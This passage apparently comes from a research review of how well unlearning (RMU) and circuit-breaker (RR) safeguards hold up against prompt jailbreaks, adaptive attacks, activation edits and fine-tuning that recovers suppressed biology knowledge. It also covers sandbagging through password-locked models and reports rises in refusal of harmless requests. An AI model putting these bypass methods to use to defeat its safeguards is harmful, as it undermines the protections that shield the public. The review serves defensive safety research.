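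A question about forgotten material pulls the activations for the whole prompt toward the distant cluster, which also explains why it can spoil the answer to an ordinary question in the same prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten data works as an "unlearning signal", and that when the signal appears the model "simulates ignorance". They trace this to the gradient-ascent loss. The loss in effect trains the model to increase its error whenever a certain text is in the prompt, and the model can do this by recognizing the text.

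The location of the changes fits this reading. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put activations and weights from the original model back into an unlearned one and found that fine-tuning had mainly changed coefficients that control the output, leaving the stored knowledge in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning in five languages. The activations remained very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only near the end.

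That is later than in RMU or RR, whose developers chose to intervene at earlier layers. In both cases, though, the early processing of the text is mostly unchanged, and the model needs some of that processing to detect that it should fail on the text.

Results on TOFU may understate or overstate how well deletion would work on real hazards. Researchers fine-tune the model on facts about invented authors shortly before they try to remove those facts. Ren and colleagues note that such knowledge is more separate from the model's other knowledge, and easier to control, than what a model learns in its original training.

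### Pushing in other directions

RMU's target is random, which raises the question of whether its direction matters. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with directions that represent concepts. For truthfulness, for example, they trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones and used the probe's weights as the direction. Their target for each hazardous text was its original activation plus a multiple of the concept vector.

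Training Zephyr-7B toward truthfulness lowered its WMDP scores almost as far as training it toward a random vector. Its average over biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4 percent to 28.2 with truthfulness and 25.6 with the random vector. Training toward truthfulness also raised its score on one set of multiple-choice questions about truthful answers, from 39.0 to 44.9 percent. Training Llama-3-8B toward refusal on hazardous text had the side effect of making it refuse 100 percent of the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8 percent.

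Training can bring a WMDP score close to guessing by pushing the model toward truthfulness or refusal, without finding and removing anything specific to weapons. The direction of the push sometimes matters, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random vector lowered the score only from 64.4 to 58.8 percent, while two vectors associated with step-by-step reasoning and worked examples lowered it to about 42 percent.

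The push must have a consistent direction. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every training step, Zephyr-7B's score fell only from 54.4 to 53.1 percent, and its activations on hazardous text kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original ones. With a fixed vector, the similarity fell to 0.11. Pushes in unrelated directions cancel out. Zou and colleagues had similarly found that drawing a new random target for circuit breakers at each step failed if the target's numbers were centered on zero but worked if they were all positive, probably because all-positive vectors share a general direction and don't cancel out.

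*Beyond forgetting* also tests the effect of adding concept vectors to the activations while the model runs, without any training. This changed how truthful the answers were, but scores on hazardous questions (WMDP) and on general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together. Adding a vector alone is therefore not selective, and training ties its effect to hazardous text. The researchers accept that their methods may amount to "superficial masking" and don't claim true erasure.

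### Knowledge that stays readable

Li and colleagues' linear probe could only select one of four answers, whereas Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built probes that generate the answer as text. The last part of a language model is a *decoder*, which turns the final activations into a probability for each possible next token. The researchers trained a new decoder for each layer on part of the forget set, then tested whether it could answer questions from the rest of the set.

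Information that a model no longer gives in its answers after unlearning can often still be decoded from its activations. One question in a benchmark of news articles was what year a television presenter had hosted a particular party. After unlearning with one method, the model answered 2004, but a decoder reading its layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Reisizadeh and colleagues found substantial leakage of this kind on the news benchmark, on TOFU and on WMDP. The unlearning method RMU had looked robust to linear probes, but models unlearned with RMU also leaked information when the probe could generate free-form text.

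They explain how this is possible with a theorem. Let $S$ be the sensitive information, $R$ the final activations, $Z$ the token that the model produces and $C$ the text so far. The *mutual information* $I(S;R)$ measures how much someone who sees $R$ learns about $S$. Under the theorem's assumptions,

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

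The term $\mu_S$ is the part of the activation that varies with the sensitive information $S$ along one direction. $N(\mu_S)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ both describe how widely it varies, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in that direction, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the decoder responds to the direction. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about $S$. Even then, the activations can contain information about $S$. If $N(\mu_S)$ is 15 times $\tau^2$, they carry at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits, enough to pick one of four equally likely answers.

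The theorem proves that a model's activations can contain readable information that the model doesn't output, but not that any particular model's do. It also describes a decoder that ignores part of its input, whereas RMU disrupts the activations long before they reach the decoder. The evidence that information remains readable after RMU therefore comes from the probes.

Probes can overstate or understate what a model knows. A powerful probe may itself supply the knowledge it was supposed to find in the model. A related technique searches for artificial inputs that make a model produce a given answer, and Ren and colleagues note that it too can extract "knowledge" the model never had. Reisizadeh and colleagues guard against this by testing their decoder on questions it wasn't trained on, though these may still overlap with training questions about the same news story or author.

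A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to tell passages that a model had memorized, such as a standard software license, from paraphrases that it hadn't. After one kind of training designed to defeat the probe, a fresh probe got every answer wrong. Because the question was yes-or-no, reversing those answers would make them all correct, so the information was still there. An auditor who saw only an accuracy of zero might wrongly conclude that the passage had been erased.

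Rupa and Andy trained a small model to recall a single sentence, and the probe still scored 100 percent after each of five unlearning methods, including RMU. Their RMU results on Pythia-70M, a small model trained on ordinary text, are much weaker evidence. RMU barely reduced that model's recall, so the test could show little about whether the probe still works after a model appears to forget. The test also used few passages, and when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the best score across several layers still reached 92.9 percent about one time in twenty.

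In one experiment on Pythia-70M, researchers took the direction that a probe used to detect memorization and removed it from the activations at one layer. The sign of memorization at that layer mostly disappeared, but the model still recited the memorized text almost as well as before. The model didn't need the signal that the probe detected in order to recite the text. A trace that a probe can read may therefore be of no help in recovering the content, and removing it may provide no protection against misuse.

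Other work does link traces in activations to recovery of the forgotten data. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) divides the information about forgotten data into what the model has lost and what its activations carry both before and after unlearning. Models that kept more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model so that their probes could extract as little information as possible. When later fine-tuned, it also regained less of the forgotten news text than a model trained specifically to resist such fine-tuning.

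Activations provide strong evidence that in RMU and RR a learned detector triggers a disruption, and that much of the hazardous knowledge survives it, at least in Zephyr-7B. They provide weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with that knowledge. Subtracting the junk direction from Zephyr-7B required access to the weights and, in this case, a copy of the original model, which an attacker could have used instead. Training a probe requires questions with known answers, and an attacker with only prompt access can neither train a probe nor subtract the direction.

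## What tests through prompts show

An attacker with only a chat window has to keep rewording a request until the model gives a usable answer. Most of the evidence that interruption works comes from tests of this kind of attack, and the best known are in the 2024 paper that introduced representation rerouting.

### The 2024 experiments

Zou and colleagues added RR to two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared each with its original on harmful requests from HarmBench, both plain and under nine attacks. RR's training included none of these attacks, and the researchers removed any training example that closely resembled a HarmBench request. But they chose some training settings by testing them on ready-made attack prompts from a separate part of HarmBench.

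These were the attack success rates, in percent:

| Condition | What the attacker needs | Mistral-7B | With RR | Llama-3-8B | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Text | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Text | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Translated requests | Text | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| TAP-T (automated) | Text | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR (automated) | Text | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
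| Prefilling | Control of the answer's first words | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| AutoDAN (automated) | The model's probabilities | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG (automated) | Weights | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Altered input numbers | Weights | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | Weights | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Five of the ten conditions need only text. Across those five, RR lowered the average from 64.9 to 12.0 percent on Mistral and from 15.2 to 2.9 percent on Llama. Llama's refusal training already stopped most text-only attacks, so most of the improvement in its overall average came from attacks that require more access.

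The models lost little of their ordinary ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama's from 8.05 to 8.00. But both refused harmless requests more often. On 500 ordinary chatbot requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent and Llama's from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

Other researchers had trained a version of Mistral specifically to resist GCG. It complied with 7.8 percent of requests under that attack, compared with 11.2 percent for RR, but it complied with 68.7 percent under TAP-T, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. This supports the defenders' claim that interruption generalizes better than training against a known attack.

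Zou and colleagues also tested RR on an *agent*, a model that can take actions by calling software functions. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing a woman to say she had won a $10 million lottery and must reply to claim it. The original Llama complied with 58 percent of them. The RR version, which was trained with examples of harmful function calls, complied with 8 percent. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with the name of a function, compliance rose to 82 percent without RR and 14 percent with it. Instructing the original model to behave safely lowered its compliance under forcing only from 82 to 78 percent. RR did not reduce the agent's score on a standard test of function calling.

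A third experiment used images altered to make a model that accepts pictures comply with harmful requests. RR lowered compliance from 91.0 to 14.3 percent.

### Watching the whole answer

The same researchers compared RR with their probe, which stops an answer if any token looks harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it would block harmless requests about as often as RR did. Across five conditions, the original Mistral had an average attack success rate of 80.6 percent. The best probe reduced this to 14.3 percent, and RR reduced it to 11.2 percent. On Llama, the average fell from 32.6 percent to 6.8 percent with the probe and 3.1 percent with RR.

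The probe therefore achieved 96 percent of RR's reduction on Mistral and 87 percent on Llama without scrambling anything. Zou and colleagues attribute the probe's success largely to its monitoring of the whole generation. RR also acts throughout the generation, which probably explains much of its benefit, but they would have needed to test a probe that read only the request to confirm this. The results may also overstate the probe's effectiveness, since it faced no adaptive attacks.

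The probe has a practical advantage for a company that runs its own model, because it can also alert the company to harmful requests. If the developer publishes the weights, RR has the advantage, because a user can leave out a separate probe.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

An average over ten conditions reflects an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker would keep whichever method works. Against Mistral with RR, AutoDAN never succeeded and PAIR succeeded 23.3 percent of the time, so someone who tried every attack would get answers to at least 23.3 percent of the requests, compared with the average of 9.8 percent. *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route requests between models, recommends reporting a separate rate for each attack template, instead of a mean, for any defense that depends on a model recognizing something.

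Even a perfect score leaves some statistical doubt. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials, the usual 95 percent upper limit on its true success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

With ten trials, the limit is 30.8 percent, the figure that *False Floors* reports for a group of agent defenses that had blocked every attack. With 100 trials it is 3.6 percent, and with 1,000 it is 0.4 percent. Running more trials lowers the limit, but it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. It does not cover new attacks designed by someone who has studied the defense.

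Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defenses. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, and 100 percent of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attacks can produce outputs that an automated judge wrongly scores as successes.

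The result from Nasr and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the claim that interruption resists attacks nobody has invented yet. However, their attacker had more access than an ordinary chat user. It was a language model that had the description of the method from the defense's paper and received graded scores based partly on the probabilities that the defended model gave to harmful text. It also had at least 160 attempts at each request. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much work it would take.

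Whether interruption is sufficient for a hosted model depends on how many days a person with an ordinary account would need to find wording that gets past the trigger. A success rate of 100 percent means that every harmful request in the test had some such wording, but it doesn't measure how long finding it would take.

Nasr and colleagues' explanation of the failure is less convincing than their result. They group circuit breakers with defenses trained on examples of known attacks, and argue that such training doesn't carry over to new attacks. But RR trains on harmful answers, regardless of which attack might produce them. If it fails against new attacks, the reason must be something else, such as a harmful answer that doesn't produce the activations the trigger was trained to respond to.

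### How noise misleads an automated search

Interruption can also make a model look safer than it is by disrupting the automated attacks used to test it. A typical automated attack changes a few words, keeps the change if it makes the harmful answer more likely, and repeats. GCG in its standard form tries 512 changes at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a 20-token string. A search like this needs a score that improves gradually as the string gets closer to working.

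When a trigger fires, it fills the model's activations with noise. A wording that almost avoids the trigger may then score no better than one that is far from avoiding it. Without a difference in scores to guide it, the search stops and the tester records a failed attack, even though a wording that works may still exist.

A combination lock with four ten-digit dials has the same property. A thief who hears a click whenever a dial is in the right position needs at most 40 tries. If the lock is silent, the thief may need 10,000. But anyone who learns the combination can still open the silent lock at once. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues write that their own search program would in effect become a random search if it received only a yes or no after each attempt.

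*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defends a model by giving attackers misleading feedback. Many automated attacks use a second language model, the judge, to score each reply for harmfulness, then use the score to plan the next message. D-Judge leaves the defended model unchanged but rewrites its replies so that they keep their meaning and get misleading scores. Across five attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the average success rate from 45.6 to 10.7 percent.

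So attack success can fall sharply without any change in the information a model has learned or in what it will write. D-Judge works on the text of replies, so the experiment can't measure how much of RR's or RMU's resistance comes from noisy activations. Noise did not protect circuit breakers from the adaptive attack, because the attack's graded scores were still useful enough to guide it.

Slowing the search for a working prompt still helps, at least until someone shares one. But noise may not slow people who write prompts by hand and judge the replies themselves.

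### Harm spread over a conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, which consist of one message and one answer. Chatbots allow long exchanges, in which an attacker can approach a harmful subject gradually through questions that each look harmless.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested the released RR version of Llama-3-8B with an automated attack of this kind. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2 percent of the time on the original model and 54.2 percent on the RR version. With at most 200 attempts per model, this ten-point gap is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

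The results varied a lot by subject. RR lowered the success rate from 55.6 to 7.1 percent for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, but only from 66.7 to 62.5 percent for a guide to engineering a dangerous pathogen. These figures are approximate because the automated judge's ratings didn't always match the researchers' own view of what counted as success. The researchers also carried out five successful attacks on the RR model by hand to have examples they could be sure of.

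They used these five to study why the trigger had failed. They trained a classifier on the RR model's activations that could tell harmful single-turn answers from harmless ones with 99.9 percent accuracy. Then they showed the model the same harmful answer with more or less of the conversation before it. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier usually labeled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose again.

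The answer was worded identically each time, so the difference came from what preceded it. This counts against the idea that a harmful answer involves the same processing whichever trick led to it. The number of messages didn't seem to matter in itself, because the classifier gave nearly identical results when the researchers put the whole conversation into one prompt. Limiting users to single messages would therefore not necessarily restore the protection.

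Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the classifier may have picked up some other difference between conversations and single requests, and there are only five examples. Still, their explanation fits the attack results.

Circuit breakers performed better in a later test by Gong and colleagues, where they reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6 to 17.0 percent. One of the five was the attack that Bullwinkel's team had used. It succeeded 61.0 percent of the time on the original model, about as often as in the earlier study. With circuit breakers, it succeeded only 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent in the earlier study.

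The two teams used different harmful requests and different rules for success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not directly compare published multi-turn results because of differences like these, and because studies also vary in how many turns they allow and when they stop. Circuit breakers probably help in conversations, but how much depends heavily on the test. Neither study found anything close to the 3.8 percent average from the single-turn experiments.

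### A test in which circuit breakers made Llama less safe

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) reports that circuit breakers made Llama-3's answers less safe but Mistral's safer. When Llama-3 was given 100 adversarial prompts, an automated classifier judged 84 percent of the original model's answers safe, compared with 65 percent with circuit breakers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On Mistral, the safe share rose from 44 to 74 percent with circuit breakers.

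Chu and colleagues may not have tested the original method. They describe circuit breakers as moving activations toward a "pre-defined refusal direction", but the original method, RR, has no such target. Zou and colleagues mentioned a refusal direction as something to try in future work. Chu and colleagues also don't identify which circuit-breaker model they used, so it could be the released RR model or a variant with a different target.

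Other results suggest that RR makes Llama safer. In the 2024 tests, GCG, the same type of attack, succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time against Llama with RR, and the protected model was at least somewhat safer than the original in both multi-turn studies. The 65 percent figure justifies repeating the test with a known model, but it is too weak to show that RR makes Llama-3 less safe.

### Rewording questions for RMU

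Prompt tests of RMU usually measure whether a model can answer the WMDP questions again. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reworded the questions in many ways, translated them, and placed solved examples from other subjects before them. The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.3 percent on the biology questions. The RMU version scored 14.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it often gave no answer. The most effective rewording raised its score to 29.3 percent, slightly above guessing.

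Doshi and Stickland report that simple prompts can raise accuracy more than tenfold, but the largest increases were in models trained with a different method, LLMU, which uses gradient ascent. One LLMU model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0 to 17.8 percent, which is still worse than guessing. RMU was more vulnerable when they used it to remove biology in general from Llama-3-8B. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised that model's score from 13.6 to 37.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the original model.

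*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight methods and also finds RMU robust to prompting, but a simple change to the prompt brought the accuracy of another method, ELM, back to 57.3 percent. Łucki and colleagues found text that restores RMU's missing answers across many questions, but they used the model's weights to search for it.

These results are good news for a company that offers an RMU-trained model through a chat window. They don't show whether RMU removes knowledge or only blocks it, because a prompt would fail either way. Doshi and Stickland conclude that models learn a filter under both methods, but their main evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which fine-tuning the models on unrelated text brought the scores back up.

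### What other safeguards can add

A company can combine interruption with other safeguards, so interruption doesn't have to stop every attack alone. When Gong and colleagues used circuit breakers and D-Judge together, the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks fell to 3.0 percent. If the two defenses had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 4.0 percent. They therefore seem to have shared few weaknesses, at least against attacks that nobody had adapted to the pair.

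Adaptive attackers are a harder test. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors for *prompt injections*, malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three detectors and 71 percent of the time against the fourth, and could still get past several guardrails combined. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers but not a solution. Their search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company can keep secret.

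Adding a different type of safeguard may help more than adding another detector. *False Floors* warns that attackers can manipulate any signal that depends on a model recognizing harmful content. RR, RMU and most filters rely on such signals. The paper suggests that rules about who the user is or which tools an agent may use, which don't rely on these signals, may well be sound, but its experiments did not cover them.

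A company can also watch for suspicious patterns and limit how often someone can try. An attack that needs at least 160 attempts per request gives the company many chances to notice it. Limits also make an attacker less likely to get a harmful answer by chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares ten answers to each of a set of jailbreak prompts. For nearly one prompt in five, a judge gave at least one answer the lowest possible harmfulness score and at least one the highest. An attacker or tester who got only one answer to such a prompt would often have missed the harmful one.

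Limits on attempts work less well against a crowd. Nasr and colleagues organized a prompt-injection contest with more than 500 participants. In one challenge, where a defense called MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded. A strict limit would have stopped most of the participants, but together they beat every challenge. The contest didn't include circuit breakers, so it is only indirect evidence about interruption.

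All these additional safeguards depend on a company standing between the user and the model. In a downloaded copy, only the trigger remains.

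## What tests with access to the weights show

The main objection to interruption is that anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. Because training added the trigger, further training might remove it. If the knowledge is still there, the attacker recovers a working model without having to teach it any virology. Subtracting one direction from Zephyr-7B's activations had already restored much of what RMU suppressed. Fine-tuning is a more general attack because the attacker doesn't need to know where in the model the trigger acts.

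Fine-tuning can also mislead researchers who use it to test whether knowledge has been removed. An RMU model that answers virology questions after training on virology papers may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the papers. Feng, Xu and colleagues find in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add a lot of new information to the model, which could make a successful removal look like a failure. A convincing test has to use training text that doesn't contain the answers.

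### Ten examples from the retain set

Łucki and colleagues ran such a test on three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the released RMU model. The second was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less probable. The third was trained to prefer refusals with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary form of safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which covers subjects the model should still know, such as general biology. They also tried three attacks that required no further training.

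These were the scores on WMDP's biology questions, in percent. The original model scored 64.4.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding a prefix to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

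For RMU, the rise from 29.9 to 61.6 percent is about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten texts on other subjects can't teach a model 400 facts about hazardous biology, so nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. Scores on general knowledge changed by less than two points. With 1,000 retain examples, all three versions recovered completely.

A later project report on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes fine-tuning an RMU version of Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, which are even further from biology. The model's biology score rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the original model. Its general-knowledge score fell slightly, so the training had not simply made it better at multiple-choice tests. By contrast, a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent gained about 28 points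 in biology and 30 in general knowledge, probably because the mathematics training repaired a broadly damaged model.

RMU did worse than ordinary safety training under every attack in the table. NPO held up best under all of them, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the general-knowledge score by six points, while RMU lowered it by one.

Subtracting a single direction had left about 29 percent of the biology score lost to RMU unrecovered, which might have reflected real damage to the model's knowledge. Łucki and colleagues recovered the whole loss by removing a separate direction at each layer, so RMU seems to have destroyed almost none of the knowledge this test measures.

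The prefix is a different kind of threat. The researchers fitted it to only six questions, but it worked across the whole test. Finding it required access to the weights, but anyone with a chat window could paste it in. An attacker facing a closed model would have to find a prefix another way, or hope that one found on a similar open model also worked on the closed one.

### Testing with independent facts

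If knowledge returns after training on ten unrelated examples, that is good evidence it survived, but so little training might fail to reveal knowledge that more training would. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that allows much more training without teaching the model the answers.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be no different in the two cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method,

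$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

so someone who examined the unlearned weights would learn nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. In *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, a shorter account of the work, Roger explains that the retraining should make the model "try" to answer. If it then gets the remaining facts right, it must have still contained them after the unlearning.

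They applied RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. Each retraining used 628 facts, with 157 others held back for the test. They report the results as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

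The 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. A model that knew nothing would score 25 percent on four-option questions. If the original model scored 65 percent, that would be a recovery rate of 38 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about 80 percent of the knowledge beyond guessing survived.

Applying RMU more forcefully didn't stop retraining from bringing back the dates, even when Deeb and Roger made it so strong that the model's accuracy on the subjects it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent. A developer could ruin the model this way and still leave the hazardous facts recoverable.

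The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. The researchers taught it the birth years of made-up people, then tried to remove that knowledge. Recovery was below 35 percent, which may be little better than guessing, for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore make some methods look more effective than they are, though this didn't happen with RMU.

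A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low one doesn't prove that it was removed. Each fact might be hidden in a separate way, so that revealing some wouldn't help recover the others. The test also works only for facts, since nobody can divide a skill such as programming into independent pieces.

Deeb and Roger concede that removal is "stronger than strictly required" for safety, and that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks with all its knowledge in place. They prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and developers have tended to overestimate it. That argument applies to hosted models, but their experiments make a better case for removal when someone can retrain the model.

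### The same model under both kinds of attack

Che and colleagues tested RR alongside seven other methods. They used each one to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried five attacks through the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. For four of the methods, the table gives the WMDP biology scores in percent and each model's MT-Bench conversation score.

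| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

RR had the best overall balance between suppressing biology and preserving other abilities. Prompt attacks barely raised its biology score, but tampering brought it back to within four points of the original model's. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. A single update raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

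Some of these attacks trained on the forget set, so the objection from Feng and colleagues applies to them. But one update is unlikely to have taught a model a quarter of the answers to a biology test.

The prompt column may make RR and RMU look stronger than they are. Che and colleagues used existing attacks, the best of which raised RMU's score to 34 percent. A prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed specifically for RMU reached 53.9 percent, though on a different model. An attack designed for RR might also do better than the existing ones.

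Che and colleagues suggest also using tampering to evaluate hosted models, as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompt attacks might achieve. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models they tested. But for RR, the estimate is 66 percent, compared with 28 percent measured for the best prompt attack. A company that relied on the estimate would have to reject a safeguard that might be good enough for a model kept on its own servers.

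### Why relearning is fast

One explanation is that unlearning adds something to a model instead of taking something away. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron pushes a model toward a given answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by its effect on the answer's probability:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

A neuron with a positive $A$ supports the answer $y$ to the question $x$, and one with a negative $A$ opposes it. If unlearning erased a fact, the supporting neurons should weaken. In most of the models, the larger change was that opposing neurons became stronger. Retraining can therefore bring back the answer just by disturbing the opposing neurons.

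The researchers tested this with facts about celebrities. After using RMU to make a small Llama model forget the facts, they retrained it on a tenth of them. Its accuracy on other forgotten facts that it had been getting wrong rose from zero to 53 percent. Retraining on unrelated instructions raised it to only 14 percent. The benchmark sets chance at 33 percent, so 14 percent is no evidence of recovered knowledge.

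Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the speed by the directions in which unlearning moves activations. A model's activations on hazardous text vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones. With a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive how much of the change along direction $k$ an attacker reverses in $T$ steps:

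$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, the attacker has reversed 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3 percent.

This suggests leaving the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss so that training has to change the minor ones. The researchers tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's test. After standard RMU, retraining raised the biology score from 26.7 to 49.8 percent. After the best new combination, the score rose only from 22.8 to 26.4 percent, and general knowledge was almost unchanged.

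The winning combination started from a loss much like RR's, which turns activations at right angles to the originals. On its own, that loss was just as easy to undo by retraining, after which the model scored 58.8 percent. Most of the improvement came from adding an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update, which lowered the score to 29.7 percent. So training like RR's isn't necessarily easy to undo. But these figures come mainly from one type of attack, and a low score after retraining doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

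### A test in which fine-tuning failed

The best evidence for RR's resistance to tampering comes from research on *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained models to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the correct answers without the password.

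Their method finds a direction $v$ that separates the model's activations with and without the password. It then sets each activation's position along that direction to the value $t^*$ that it has when the password is present:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^*v$$

If $v = (1,0)$ and $t^* = 7$, an activation of $(-3,4)$ becomes $(7,4)$, with only the first number changed.

On a model with only the password lock, a simple fixed edit recovered 99 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. With RR added, the same edit recovered −11 percent, so the model did slightly worse than before the edit. More complicated fixed edits recovered at most 2 percent, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. Le and colleagues argue that RR disrupts the activations again in later layers each time the model runs, which undoes any fixed repair made earlier.

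With the password, however, the model's accuracy stayed within four points of its accuracy without RR, which showed that the knowledge was still there. The researchers could also undo the protection by removing RR's adapter, the small set of additional weights that contains all of RR's changes to the model. That left only the password lock, which they already knew how to defeat. A developer could merge the adapter into the main weights before publishing them, so that attackers couldn't remove it separately, but this would give no protection if the original model were also public, as Llama-3 is.

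The 19 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Che and colleagues achieved by tampering with RR. The tasks were different, and an attacker in the password experiment had to overcome a lock as well as a circuit breaker. A failed fine-tuning attempt is also weak evidence that attempts with other settings would fail. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning overcame RepNoise, a method designed to resist it, once they had searched through enough settings.

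### Recall and usable text

Most of these experiments measure whether a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice test. An attacker needs paragraphs of correct instructions, and a model can recover the ability to answer test questions without recovering the ability to write those instructions.

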